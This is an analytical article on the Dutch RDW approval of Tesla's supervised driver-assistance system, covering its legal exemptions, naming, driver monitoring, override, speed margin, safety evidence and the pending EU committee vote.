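The approval has two legal bases. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements under UN Regulation 171 and under exemptions based on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. Article 39 allows exemptions for new technology if it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Ford's hands-off motorway system also has an Article 39 approval.

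RDW does not list the exemptions in its public explanations. The clearest account comes from the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), which reviewed the Dutch approval and described three departures from current law:

- The driver may keep their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads, while existing rules allow this only on motorways.
- The car may adapt its speed to other traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit.
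- A single end-to-end system does the driving, while parts of the rules assume separate systems or functions.

The rest presumably falls under Regulation 171, including the rules on driver information, status display, override and deactivation. The version of the regulation matters, particularly for override. Six days after the approval, ETSC asked in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) whether RDW had applied the 01 series. RDW did not name the series in its April statement or in a longer explanation in June.

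ETSC also wrote that the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series. That looks right, since the 02 series limits hands-off driving to highways and highway-like roads.

### The name and the information for drivers

RDW approved the system under its old name and explained in the same announcement that a car with "Full Self Driving" does not drive itself. Germany's transport ministry considered the name misleading. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Tesla offered to change it while seeking German support. According to RDW, the new name appears on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, despite the California ruling on its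 earlier product names.

The name "Tesla Assisted Driving" at least describes assistance, but people who bought "Full Self-Driving" may still expect just as much of the car after the name in the menu has changed. An assessor should therefore question existing owners as well as new buyers.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that drivers in the Netherlands must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. That is more than paragraph 5.6 of Regulation 171 requires. The quiz's value depends on its questions, whether drivers can guess until they pass, and whether everyone who uses the car has to take it.

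Tesla warns in the manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes, and that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp bends. Yet Traficom found that the system will also overtake on winding two-way roads, where bends and hills can block the cameras' view. Preventing it from overtaking there would be safer than relying on drivers to have read the warning.

### Status display and switching off

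Neither of RDW's explanations covers how the car shows whether the system is off, in stand-by or active. Traficom does say that the system can operate without identifying lane markings. It should therefore drop into stand-by less often than ordinary lane centring, which would make its mode easier to follow.

The drawback is that drivers have no visible cue when a scene is unlike anything in the network's training data, whereas they can expect ordinary lane centring to stop when they see the lane markings end.

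ETSC asked how RDW had dealt with the American investigation into whether Tesla's system warns drivers when glare or dust blinds its cameras. RDW had already stated that the European and American software versions are not comparable. That may well be true, but it does not show that the European version warns drivers. An assessor could test this for glare by driving a car towards a low sun.

There is just as little public information on deactivation. RDW explains that drivers who are consistently inattentive temporarily cannot switch the system on, but it does not explain how drivers switch it off. Regulation 171 requires that drivers be able to do so at all times, and Traficom's account does not suggest an exemption from this requirement.

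National approval also complicates driving across borders. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* pointed out in April that a driver leaving the country would probably have to deactivate the system at the border. On a motorway, the border may be marked only by a sign. If the car switches the system off automatically, it should warn the driver well in advance. If the driver has to do it, they need to know which countries recognise the approval.

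### Taking back the steering

Traficom's most detailed concern is that a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to reach for it before overriding the system. The wheel may be turning at that moment, and the driver also has to keep watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip.

The system can react faster than a person in some situations, so Traficom concludes that the driver must anticipate its mistakes and may need to take over before the car requests it. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor that has tested the American version, told WardsAuto that "coming back into the loop after long periods of reduced engagement is difficult".

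Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that drivers in Europe now have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. At those speeds, they no longer need the extra step of taking hold of the wheel before they can steer. But most EU countries limit motorway traffic to 130 km/h or less, so the rule will matter mainly on unrestricted German motorways, if Germany admits the system, and to drivers who exceed the limit. Drivers may still keep their hands off the wheel on the Finnish two-way roads that worried Traficom, where limits are generally 60 to 100 km/h.

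Traficom nevertheless recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). It was presumably satisfied with the answers it received. A trial in which ordinary drivers, with their hands in their laps, face a sudden steering error would be a stronger answer, but neither RDW's explanations nor Traficom's June assessment mentions one.

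### Checking that the driver is ready

Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management", so the safety case depends on the car keeping the driver attentive. According to RDW, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are available to take the wheel. If the driver is not attentive enough, the car signals until the driver responds. RDW says reading a newspaper at the wheel is neither permitted nor possible.

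ETSC asked how the car detects that the driver's hands are available, whether one hand is enough, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone. These are good questions, since Ford's monitoring failed to detect when drivers' hands were busy in the IIHS tests. ETSC also requested figures on the monitoring's accuracy and on reaction times in hands-off driving, and asked how RDW had assessed over-reliance after weeks or months of use.

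In its June explanation, RDW calls the driver monitoring continuous and strict but gives no figures for undetected phone use, late warnings or reaction times. Videos from the US of drivers asleep with the system on make ETSC's questions somewhat urgent, though they may show different software.

Tesla has since tightened the monitoring, and the car now warns inattentive drivers earlier, according to Jakobi. Outsiders cannot judge how much this helps without figures from before and after the change.

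### The speed margin

The original approval let drivers set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Speed affects oversight because it determines how far the car travels before the driver can react. The table assumes a speed limit of 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s².

| Setting | Speed | Distance in one second | Braking distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the limit | 50 km/h | 14 m | 14 m |
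| 10% above | 55 km/h | 15 m | 17 m |
| 50% above | 75 km/h | 21 m | 31 m |

Traficom reports two justifications for the margin: the car sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and Tesla argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it. Traficom replied that the feature also enables deliberate speeding, which is common in Finland. Sweden and Norway also raised concerns about the feature, according to EVwire, and it became one of the main obstacles to an EU decision.

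Germany and Tesla agreed on a 10% speed margin in September. RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November at Tesla's request, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW found that the change had no adverse or unintended effects and that the existing approval could remain unchanged.

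The cut is a clear improvement, but if the car misreads an 80 km/h limit as 50 km/h, it can now drive at only 55 km/h, and the driver may have to press the accelerator to keep up with traffic. The Benavides crash involved the same kind of override, so an assessor should test what the European system does when a driver accelerates to correct a misread limit.

### The safety evidence and the confidential file

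In April, RDW said that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. ETSC asked for evidence that the system provides a benefit beyond emergency braking and lane keeping, which EU cars must have anyway.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes how the authority reached its view. RDW compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system against data from recent Teslas without it. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The comparison suits ETSC's question because recent Teslas that comply with EU rules already have the compulsory safety functions, but RDW did not publish the results.

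The distance is also short for measuring crash rates. Even if the test cars had no crashes, 1.8 million kilometres would show only that the rate is below one per 600,000 kilometres, at 95% confidence. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials. If the same was true elsewhere, the data show how the system performs under trained supervision, which most buyers will not provide.

Between the approval and mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands drove about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". If that means no crashes, and the system was on throughout, the crash rate is below one per 8 million kilometres. RDW does not specify either point in its explanation. In late November it reported only that no relevant incident had required it to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).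 That is a weaker claim, since an authority can receive incident reports without finding a reason to act. Tesla sends RDW these reports monthly instead of annually, so RDW should notice a problem sooner than usual.

RDW also softened its conclusion. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it called it "at least as safe", which is the level Article 39 requires.

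A Reuters investigation found that Tesla had given RDW its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers described as misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied Tesla had provided misleading data. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026).

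Both sides may be partly right, because RDW could have received poor statistics but based its decision on better ones. But if American and European software are not comparable, as RDW insists, Tesla's American record, including crashes, can't be used as evidence for or against the European system.

The assessment file could settle much of this dispute, but it is not public. According to Popa, the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested that in 2024. RDW explains that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it during type approval, and it handles about 50,000 approvals a year on that basis. Other authorities can see more than the public can. Traficom, for example, reviewed documents with RDW and Tesla.

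Confidentiality is easier to accept in an ordinary approval, because anyone can read the rules the product had to meet. But RDW exempted Tesla's system from some of those rules and has not published what Tesla had to show instead. It could release the list of exemptions, the pass criteria, the error rates of the driver monitoring and its definition of a relevant incident without revealing how the neural network works. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports from internal emails that Tesla pressed RDW during the review, which strengthens the case for publishing. The pressure doesn't show that RDW gave way, but publishing the criteria would help RDW prove that it did not.

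An outside assessor with a current Tesla and a test track could still measure the override force, try the off switch in every mode, time the attention warnings and check whether the camera detects a phone in the driver's hand. These tests would not show how often the network makes dangerous mistakes across millions of kilometres, or whether RDW's comparison was fair. A trial with ordinary drivers would show whether they can correct a given mistake, but not how often they would need to.

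### Recognition and the EU vote

Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval on their own territory before the EU decides. By early December, twelve of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands, allowed the system. Among the others are Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Croatia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. According to Popa, the first five to follow the Netherlands did no testing of their own.

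Approval for the whole EU depends on a vote by member states in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The vote was once expected in October but has been delayed repeatedly. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting, and that its next meeting was moved from 1 to 7 December and then to 15 December. As of 5 December 2026, the vote has not taken place.

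Approval needs votes from at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has backed the system since Tesla agreed to the new name and the lower speed margin. France, which had objected to the speed margin and the driver monitoring, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout there and a quick response to feedback from French drivers.

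If all twelve recognising states vote yes, adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14, one short of the 15 needed. Germany, France and the ten countries named above, including the Netherlands, have about 59% of the EU's population, so Tesla probably needs at least one more large country or several small ones.

The system may also change again, so results from the summer may no longer apply. Jakobi describes a letter in which the European Commission indicated that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

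If the committee rejects the application, the national approvals lapse after six months. If it approves the application, Tesla may offer the system in every member state, and the Commission has to adapt EU law to the new technology. Traficom expects the legal change to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology without an exemption.
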